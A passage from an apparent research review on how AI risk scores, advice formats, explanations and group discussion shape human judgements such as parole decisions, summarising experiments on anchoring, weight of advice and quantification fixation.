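When the number is advice, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice from people's estimates before and after they see it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a member first puts a prisoner's risk at 40%, sees a score that implies 60% and settles on 55%, she has moved three quarters of the way to the score and given it a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the score and 1 if she adopts it. It can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, and an average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

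Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this approach to 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a figure that helps to decide whether a genetic test will be reliable. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, with an estimate from a working AI system on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

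Rosbach and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Overall, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. A separate measure of reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced, and more if they felt more confident while using it.

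The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Without the countdown, their average error was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. But the genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and the AI was less helpful around that cut-off. Experts who followed the AI moved from the wrong side of the cut-off to the right side in 29 cases, and from the right side to the wrong side in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). A lower average error may therefore be of little use to a board that grants or refuses according to a threshold.

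The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because the experts never did a second round without the AI's figure. An expert's first estimate contains some random error, so a second estimate two weeks later would often have been closer to the truth even without the AI. Since the AI's figure also tends to be close to the truth, the statistical model would give it some weight even if no expert had seen it. A control group that judged the images twice without help would have shown how large that weight is.

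Other experiments have produced similar weights. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI a weight of about 0.54, and an earlier finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants making forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 each to a personal AI and a human expert. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap almost completely, so the experiment gives no strong evidence that people give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. The weights also depend heavily on the method. They were 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert when calculated with the formula above, after the researchers dropped cases where the advice was close to the first estimate.

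An AI's answer can also remove doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice reduced the rate of "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 18, while confidence rose sharply. Raising the stakes did not protect people's accuracy. The pathologists' confidence also rose with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A committee member who no longer feels unsure has no reason to ask a question, so this loss of doubt could matter more to a committee than a shift of a few points in an estimate.

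### A score in place of words

Domin and Klawitter (2025), in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers’ Ethical Decision-Making*, tested a situation closer to a release committee's. They asked people with management experience to imagine deciding whether clients could use an AI system their company had built. The company had already spent heavily on the system and expected clients to benefit. One group read that the system had "too much ethical risk" and that company policy ruled out such systems. The other read that it had a risk score of 25% and that the policy ruled out anything above 20%.

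The managers who read the verbal warning rated their likelihood of releasing the system at 4.65 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who saw the score rated it at 3.87, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. In later scenarios, where everybody saw a score, it made no significant difference whether the system screened students, job applicants or people claiming government benefits. When Domin and Klawitter asked for reasons, 47% of the managers without a score said the risk was close enough to the company's limit, compared with 25% of those who had one.

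Here the number made people more likely to follow a rule that they had a motive to bend. A score of 25 against a limit of 20 is much harder to dispute than "too much". Accounts of anchoring tend to overlook this benefit. But the experiment does not measure anchoring, because it did not compare high and low scores for the same system. The second group also received an explicit limit as well as a score, so either could have caused the difference. Domin and Klawitter removed 145 of their 1,100 participants for failing attention checks. In the first scenario, only the group with the score had to pass one of these checks, so the exclusions may have made that group more attentive than the other. The managers also had no private information that the score could have crowded out.

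### Collins's objection

Collins argues that researchers often mistake a reasonable response to advice for a bias. His main example is a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues on AI and anchoring, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course with the help of an AI model. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases consistent with that figure. In the test, they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers with more time were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, and the researchers took this as a sign that time reduces anchoring.

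In a second experiment, people without the AI outperformed people with it on the cases it got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided this result only by ignoring the AI completely, although they had good grounds to trust it. He thinks the AI's prediction is better described as a prior, the belief that a person starts from and then revises as evidence comes in. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time on her own and believes the AI is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the AI is right with a probability of about 79%. She should therefore follow the AI, and the mistakes she makes when it is wrong would not be due to bias.

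In the same data, however, when the AI was right, people who saw its prediction did much better than people who did not. Measures that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins adds that the experiment could observe only disagreement with the AI, so it could not distinguish a worker who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little from one who defers unless she sees a clear reason not to.

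Collins suggests that people usually move too little toward an AI's number. He cites an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had chosen to use a forecasting model could change some of its forecasts, and in one condition their changes made the forecasts worse. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

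This is a convincing criticism of how researchers use the word "bias". Showing that people move towards an AI's figure, or that they do worse when it is wrong, does not show that they moved too far. Collins's broader claim is strongest for tasks where the model has all the useful information, and he himself says that many real decisions are different. In Rastogi's second experiment, the workers could see three facts about each student that the model lacked, including how long the student studied. They were in the same position as the probation officer who knows that a prisoner's brother has died. They did about as well as the AI alone, but no better, which suggests that having a fact the model lacks is not enough if people cannot tell when to rely on it.

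### How much movement is right

The weight of advice becomes informative once there is something to compare it with. Suppose that neither the person nor the AI errs consistently in one direction, and that their errors are independent. The weight on the AI that makes the final estimate most accurate is then

w = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own error and a is the typical size of the AI's (strictly, their standard deviations). If the two make some of the same errors, because both rely on the same file, the right weight moves further towards whichever is more accurate.

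| AI's typical error compared with the person's | Right weight on the AI if errors are independent | Right weight if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.20 | 0 |
| The same | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two-thirds as large | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Half as large | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is therefore right only if the adviser and the member are equally accurate. The usual shift of 30% is right for independent advice from somebody whose errors are about one and a half times as large as one's own, but it is too small for a better adviser. If a member's estimates are typically off by 10 points and the model's by 5, moving 30% of the way leaves her with a typical error of about 7.2 points. Copying the model would reduce that to 5, and giving it a weight of 0.8 would reduce it to about 4.5, the lowest she could achieve by weighting the two estimates.

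The pathologists' weight of 0.44 would have been right if the AI's typical error was about 13% larger than their own. Even giving the AI more weight under time pressure may have been sensible. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, which gave them a reason to rely more on a system that the countdown did not affect. If 0.41 was the right weight without time pressure, the formula gives a right weight of about 0.47 under pressure, close to the 0.48 that Rosbach and colleagues found. This rough calculation assumes independent errors, but it shows that experts can give an AI more weight under time pressure without being more biased.

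Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts moved towards the AI's estimate even on images where it was worse than their own, though less far. An expert who cannot tell which of the AI's estimates are bad will do this. The smaller movement suggests that these experts could recognise bad estimates to some extent, but it is unclear whether they could have done so well enough to move even less.

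The weight that one person should give a score can be too high for a committee. If five members make independent estimates, each as accurate as the score, a member deciding alone should move halfway from their own estimate to the score, but the committee should give the score only one-sixth of the weight. Collins's defence of the individual applies to the committee only if members allow for their colleagues having seen the score too.

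### Experiments that can separate the two

To find a bias, a researcher needs to know what people would have said if they had used the information correctly. An arbitrary number makes this easy because it should be given no weight. The experiments with irrelevant legal anchors are therefore better evidence of bias than most experiments with AI, though less realistic. Another approach is to compare arbitrary and informative numbers directly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) calculates an anchoring index for each on a logarithmic scale, then subtracts the arbitrary number's index from the informative number's. A large difference means that the informative number had more influence, as it should. Any movement towards the arbitrary number is an error. The subjects were language models, but the design would work equally well with board members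 and risk scores.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied how informative the anchor was for human participants, and less informative anchors moved them less. People evidently use the number partly as a hint, which supports Collins. The pathology study could partly test this, because it has correct answers for every image and so lets us compare the experts' weights with the best possible ones. It would still need the missing round without AI.

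Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, studied a different anchor, the reviewer's own first score. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise their scores. Liu and colleagues recruited 108 researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, to review a fake paper. Half saw an animated chart with impressive results, and the other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the results looked weak. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and invited them to revise. The study used the scores of the reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start as the benchmark for the right answer.

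The reviewers who saw the frozen chart initially gave the paper an average of 5.5 out of 10, then raised it to 5.9, close to the benchmark of 6.0. Their average score for the quality of the paper's evaluation rose from 1.9 to 2.4 out of 4, matching the benchmark. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in the Conference Rebuttal Process* (Liu et al., 2023) reports no significant evidence of anchoring on either score (p = 0.61 for both). Liu and colleagues had changed their statistical test after preregistering the study, but the test they had originally planned also found no significant evidence of anchoring (p = 0.35).

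The null result does not rule out a modest effect. The frozen chart initially lowered the overall score by only half a point, so any anchoring would have been hard to detect. Among reviewers who felt unsure of their judgement, revised scores were about half a point below the benchmark, but each group had only 13 such reviewers. The trial is still relevant to a common worry that board members who write down a view before seeing a model's score will cling to it. These reviewers had given a score and justified it in writing, yet on average they moved most of the way to the benchmark once they saw better evidence.

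## Experiments on how the number is presented

A board can receive the same estimate as "72.4", "between 60 and 80", or "high", or with a paragraph of reasons beside it. The format often changes how much weight people give the estimate, but less often improves their decisions.

### What "80.0% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 old cases, the model gets 40 right, and the manual gives its accuracy as 80.0%. One more correct answer would have raised the result by two percentage points, so the digit after the decimal point carries no information. This is false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows.

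A different 50 cases would probably have given a different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a proportion p from n cases, one standard method is Wilson's formula:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The interval runs from about 67% to 89% with 40 right out of 50, and from about 76% to 83% with 400 right out of 500. The developer would need about 6,100 cases to know the accuracy to within one percentage point, and about 2.5 million to justify reporting it to one decimal place.

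The interval covers only sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of test cases. It does not cover errors in the model itself, which may, for example, treat a conviction from last year and one from twenty years ago as equally serious. Testing the model on more cases gives a better estimate of how often it is wrong but does not make it more accurate, and a board still cannot tell from that estimate whether the model is wrong about the case under review.

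The interval also applies to future cases only if they resemble the test cases. Suppose the model is right about 90% of men with short criminal records and 60% of men with long ones, and two-thirds of the test cases had short records. Its accuracy in the test is 80%. In a prison where only a third of the men have short records, the same model's accuracy is 70%. If police start making arrests for different offences, the 90% and 60% figures may also change.

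Accuracy figures in published research can also come from small tests. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), which reports an experiment on AI advice, used simple prediction models that had each been right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases and described them as 70% accurate. The figure was correct for the experiment because participants judged the same 50 cases. As an estimate of accuracy on new cases, it would have an interval of about 56% to 81%, and it would be even less reliable because the models were chosen by their test results.

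Rounding does not fully solve the problem. *confidence confusion*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that most audiences will misunderstand an estimate whether it is exact or rounded. "31.5%" misleads them about how confident the forecaster is, and "30%" misleads them about the forecaster's best guess. For readers who pay attention to detail, the forecaster can write "31.5% ± 2.5%".

### Exact figures seem more certain

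Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested how people react to exact figures. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants thought people who gave an answer such as "2,611 miles" were more confident than people who said "2,600 miles". The researchers then paid 163 people to play a price-guessing game. Players saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who gave more exact figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the players were responding to apparent confidence, which a charlatan can fake.

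People tend to round when they are unsure, so the precision of their estimates is some guide to accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates people made under uncertainty tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. The number of figures also added information beyond people's explicit confidence ratings. Software, however, prints as many digits as its programmer chose, whether the model learned from 50 cases or 50,000, so a habit of trusting precise numbers that works fairly well with colleagues can mislead a board about a score.

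Exact numbers also seem to make stronger anchors. In five studies, Janiszewski and Uy (2008, *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*) found that people moved less from an exact anchor than from a round one. They suggest that an exact number makes people think in smaller units. Someone who starts from 70 might try 60 and then 50, while someone who starts from 72.4 might try 71 and then 70, and so stop closer to the anchor.

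The first of these studies had only 43 participants, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018). FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment* lists a later replication by Chandler as successful. That replication supported the main finding but not an interaction the original paper reported. The explanation is less well supported than the effect, because the evidence that people adjust step by step away from an anchor is mixed.

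Loschelder and colleagues found that very exact opening offers in price negotiations lost force with experts, who took them as a sign of incompetence, but not with amateurs. This fits the observation in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that exact probabilities may suggest expertise unless people think the exactness is unwarranted. A board member who knows that a tool's developers tested it on 50 cases may well discount a figure of "72.4", while a member who has seen only the briefing paper has no reason to.

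### When only one side has a number

A board usually has to weigh the score against information given in words. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) studied choices that mix the two in 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They found that people tend to give a consideration more weight because it is expressed as a number, which they call quantification fixation.

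In the first experiment, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Among those who saw the ratings as numbers, 51.6% chose the five-star hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers.

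Other experiments replaced the symbols with letter grades, verbal descriptions or bar charts:

| Choice | Option counted | Chosen when its advantage was in numbers | Chosen when its disadvantage was in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
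| Employee to promote | Likelier to advance, likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker to hire, for a bonus | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, in person | Better finances, worse culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, US national sample | Better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |

In the hotel experiment and both charity experiments, changing the format reversed the majority's choice. Ambiguous wording cannot explain all of these results. In the promotion experiment, participants could read that "almost certain" meant 95% and "likely" meant 70%, and the format still made a 22-point difference.

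That experiment also found that 27.9% of people who saw both qualities in numbers chose the employee who was likelier to advance, compared with 32.7% of those who saw both in words. The difference was not statistically significant, and the distortion therefore came from mixing the two formats.

Chang and colleagues think people give more weight to numbers because they are easy to compare. Seeing that 75 is 50 more than 25 is easier than comparing "good" with "fair". They tested this with two proposals for a public park, one offering more benefit to the community and the other more efficiency. When participants saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% supported the more beneficial park if the benefit was in numbers, compared with 75.0% if the efficiency was. When other participants saw the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92, the pattern reversed, with 72.7% supporting that park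 if the benefit was in numbers and 78.4% if the efficiency was.

The national charity experiment supports the same explanation. Chang and colleagues measured both how well people handled numbers and how comfortable they felt with them, and found that only comfort made a difference. The effect was about 10 percentage points larger for each extra point on a six-point comfort scale. A board whose members are comfortable with statistics may therefore be more prone to the effect than other boards.

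Several other explanations had less support. Participants did not consider a quality more important when it was given in numbers. They remembered numbers only slightly better than words, and this did not explain their choices. The effect also persisted when they saw a range, such as $25 to $45, instead of a single price. Adding an interval to a risk score may therefore show its uncertainty more accurately without reducing its advantage over a concern expressed in words.

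But ease of comparison accounts for only part of the effect, and the experiments cannot separate actual ease from a feeling of ease. Most were online surveys that people completed alone in two or three minutes. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear or reverse in moral decisions, where some people find numbers distasteful. They also found the effect when participants considered only one hotel and decided whether to book it, which is closer to a board hearing one case at a time.

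The experiments mostly concern preferences, so they show that the format changed the choice but not which choice was right. The hiring task is an exception, because participants earned money for every trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. It showed that giving a number extra weight can help when the number is the better evidence. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better than angles scores did, so participants who saw the maths scores as numbers earned slightly more, 28 cents on average against 26.

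For the hypothetical parole board, the score is 72 and the probation officer's concern is that the man's brother has died. If the effect carries over, her colleagues will give the score more weight than they would if both were numbers or both were words. She could offer a number of her own, such as an estimate that the death roughly halves the odds of a new arrest, which would be enough to change the decision. But that estimate would be a guess, and stating a guess as a number can give it the same false authority as the score. A range would be more honest and might carry as much weight. The board could also describe the score in words. Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment suggests that either quantifying the concern or describing the score in words would lead the board to weigh the two more evenly, though it did not test these approaches in a discussion.

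### Ranges, doubts and frequencies

Developers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear it will undermine trust. In 2020, Van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments, including one on the BBC's website, using news-style statements about subjects such as immigration. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a statement that the true number could be higher or lower, while a numerical range did little to reduce trust.

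The evidence is mixed on whether showing uncertainty improves decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an estimate with an interval made better decisions than people who saw the estimate alone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment on verbal hedging by an AI, in which people accepted fewer of its answers but were no more accurate, because they had become more sceptical of both right and wrong answers.

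Explaining the uncertainty may not change much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who read an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and the three groups reported relying on the AI about equally. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, whichever explanation they read.

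Lower confidence can be useful if it leads people to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a small trial of software for planning nurses' shifts. Participants were less confident in their decisions when the software displayed uncertainty. But in other versions of the software, the less confident participants accepted more of the AI's suggestions. If this holds elsewhere, a display that makes a board member doubt her own judgement might make her more likely to follow the score.

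Frequencies give the same information as percentages but can lead to different decisions. In a 2000 study, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The frequency probably made the first group picture the violent patients. Neither group was necessarily wrong, but a prison service could change how many people it releases by rewording its reports.

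People tend to overestimate how often a warning is right when the event is rare. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in the 1990s that far more people calculate this rate correctly when they see counts instead of percentages. A board that reads "of 164 people flagged as violent, 18 were" can see at once that most of the flags were wrong. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a simpler option, a reliability band, which is a label such as low, medium or high for how stable a particular forecast is.

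### Confidence scores

Some systems attach a confidence score to each prediction. The score is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks are often badly calibrated. It cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis, but in its own question-answering experiment, the AI's confidence hardly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer.

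Even a well-calibrated score may not help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people sensibly accepted more of an AI's confident recommendations than its unconfident ones, but their decisions were no better overall. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, so they had no better answer to replace the AI's. A board is better placed if one of its members knows something about those cases.

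Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several ways of presenting an AI's answers to difficult visual puzzles. They assigned 100 people to five equal groups and selected puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The group working alone solved 24.6% of them. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each possible answer, and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences between these four groups were not significant.

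Participants did best when they saw probabilities, which may have helped them catch mistakes. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for those who read its explanations. The differences in correction rate across the four formats fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

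Cohen and colleagues then tested a simple rule on the same data. It used the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with the 60.5% that the same people solved when they read the probabilities themselves. People evidently did not fully use the information in the probabilities. The researchers devised the rule after collecting the data, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

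People can also resist an AI's verdict more when it is confident. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a fictitious AI's verdict, on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to 50 (a confident "true"). Participants learned that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it judged an account to be a lie. Their judgements were no better than the AI's alone, and sometimes worse.

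This result may be partly arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and keeps the slider near the middle ends up much further from a verdict of 45 than from a verdict of 5. That would not explain the stronger resistance to accusations, which Loconte and colleagues attribute partly to the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Parole boards may instead be more resistant to verdicts that favour the prisoner, since a wrong release attracts more public blame than a wrong refusal.

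*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment with 440 people on computer recommendations that contradicted their own judgement. Participants were less confident when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. A board member who disagrees with an AI's score may therefore be unusually hesitant when she needs to persuade her colleagues.

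### Written reasons

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested the effect of adding written reasons to AI recommendations in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the study, 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners assessed 48 entries on five criteria, three factual and two matters of judgement. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with both its recommendations and its written reasons.

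Participants' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time when they could not see its recommendations, 73% when they could, and 75% when they could also read its reasons. The effect of the reasons depended on the type of criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, its reasons had no significant effect. When it recommended failing one on a matter of judgement, the recommendation alone lowered the pass rate from 76.3% by 20.3 percentage points, and the recommendation with reasons lowered it by 31.8 points. Experts were as susceptible as the other participants.

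The reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI chose better than screeners without it, but that the group given reasons did no better than the group given only recommendations. There were also signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries, which iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes as ideas that a panel of human experts had favoured.

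Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8%, but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

On written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, explanations from an AI worked far better:

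| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI alone was right on 60% of these questions, and only the people who read its explanations did better than it. They followed it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, although they still missed over half of its mistakes. A likely reason is that a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, which isn't possible with a sentence such as "the project lacks originality". Consistent with this, Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 gave reasons for failing an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who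 clicked through more of the material were more likely to overrule it. Parole reports contain both kinds of reason, such as a missed appointment, which a member can look up, and "poor insight into his offending", which a member can't.

The most important question for crowding out is whether an AI's reasons affect people who know something the model does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI lacked and which counted more toward the correct answer than either of the other ratings. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation with or without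 its reasoning, and decided again.

With the extra rating, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version of its reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw a long version. The rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but only 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Making an independent decision first did not prevent this.

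Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew. Their data support this, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the first half, when the AI was the better judge, the reasoning also made people follow the AI slightly more, which helped them. They therefore started the second half at a higher level, which accounts for some of their smaller improvement. Every group retained most of the value of the private information.

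Explanations that show what the model took into account can also help people use their own knowledge. In a lending experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants were more likely to overrule an AI when its explanations showed that it penalised borrowers who were female or not white. In another experiment, explanations that complemented people's private information made their decisions more accurate, yet people undervalued these explanations. For the probation officer, the most useful explanation would show whether the score already reflected the man's criminal associates. She could then judge how much his brother's death should change it.

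People may also adopt an AI's reasons as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists followed it on 86% of the analytical decisions. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not clearly a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But if board members write up their decisions like this, a reader of the file could mistake the model's reasons for theirs.

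### Several models in place of one

A board could ask for predictions from several models. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 260 people in Japan. Participants predicted either a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether somebody on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made a first prediction, saw the advice of one, three or five models with short written reasons, and then made a final prediction. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. But the models were all trained on cases from the same set of 500, so they probably shared many errors.

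In two of the tasks, people were more accurate with three models than with one. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Five models were not significantly better than one in either task. On reoffending, the task closest to a parole board's work, the number of models had no significant effect on accuracy. Yet people's final answers matched the models' majority 85% of the time with five models, compared with 80% with one. Tsuchiya and Baba do not count this as greater reliance, because people did not abandon their first answers significantly more often.

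Agreement among the models had a stronger effect than their number. In the reoffending task with five models, people whose first answer differed from the majority answer switched to it 67% of the time when all five models agreed, 38% when four agreed, and 21% when three agreed. Confidence rose after unanimous advice and tended to fall when the models were closely divided.

When one of the models dissented, people kept more of their correct answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones. With three models advising on reoffending, people who were right when the majority was wrong kept their answer 42% of the time when the models were unanimous and 75% of the time when one model agreed with them. People who were wrong when the majority was right switched to the right answer 54% of the time after unanimous advice and 31% of the time after divided advice. Tsuchiya and Baba describe unanimity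 as a cause of over-reliance, but the models were more accurate when they all agreed, so following them then was often sensible. The researchers did not assign disagreement at random, so the models may have disagreed mainly on harder cases.

The greater danger is that a board will count several related outputs as separate evidence. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research showing that people working with an AI can make worse decisions when they mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Five models built on the same arrest records will all miss the crimes that led to no arrest. Their agreement can still be a useful measure of stability. For example, a note that only 45 of Singh and Castillo's 78 models rated a man high risk would show a board that his label depended heavily on the choice of model. Even if all 78 agreed, they could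 still be wrong for the same reason.

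## Experiments on groups without AI

Nearly all the participants in the format experiments decided alone, but a board talks before it votes. Discussion could weaken a number's influence, since one member may know why the number is wrong. Averaging the members' estimates would not weaken it, because if a high anchor raises every estimate by ten points, it also raises the average by ten points. So if a group is less anchored than its members were on their own, the discussion must have helped.

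### Discussion and anchors

*The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu, 2018) reports three studies of group decisions, which found that cooperative groups follow anchors. The anchor had less effect on groups that had to account for how they reached their decision, and on groups whose members had a motive to compete. De Wilde and colleagues also tested whether the anchor shifted each member's own preference early on, or led members to exchange mainly the facts that fit it. They found evidence that it shifted preferences, but none that it changed which facts members exchanged. This is mildly reassuring about selective recall, since a score that changed which facts members remembered should also change which facts they mention. The results also suggest that much of the anchor's effect occurs before the discussion is properly under way.

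Other experiments compare groups directly with individuals. In *Are groups ‘less behavioral’?*, Meub and Proeger (2017) gave individuals and groups of three 15 questions, five on factual knowledge, five on probabilities and five on prices. The anchors were the 15th and 85th percentiles of answers from people who had seen no anchor. On the factual questions, groups were anchored, but less than individuals. On probabilities and prices, they were no less anchored than individuals. *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), a reader's outline of an earlier version of the paper, gives an anchoring index of 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals across all 15 questions.

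Psychologists distinguish intellective tasks, which have an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, from judgemental tasks, on which a group can only reach agreement. One member who knows a fact can usually persuade two who don't. Nobody can demonstrate that a man's risk of a new arrest is 45% rather than 60%, so a board's central question is a judgemental task, the kind on which discussion didn't help. But members can check many of the facts behind it, such as whether the man finished a course, so a meeting may be better at correcting a wrong entry in the file than a risk estimate that is too high.

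Groups resist anchoring better on factual questions only if some member knows something about the subject. In *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024) asked 264 students for figures such as Apple's revenue in 2015. Of the students, 140 worked alone and the rest worked in groups of four, formed from a survey of who trusted whose competence. Groups in which nobody trusted anybody, and groups in which all the trust went to one person, were more anchored than both individuals and groups in which everyone trusted everyone. This is early evidence, with only 31 groups across the three kinds, but it should interest any board with one dominant expert. The result may differ from Meub and Proeger's for factual questions because these groups had very little knowledge to pool. When other students answered the Apple question without an anchor,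 their median guess was $30 million, while the true figure was about $234 billion.

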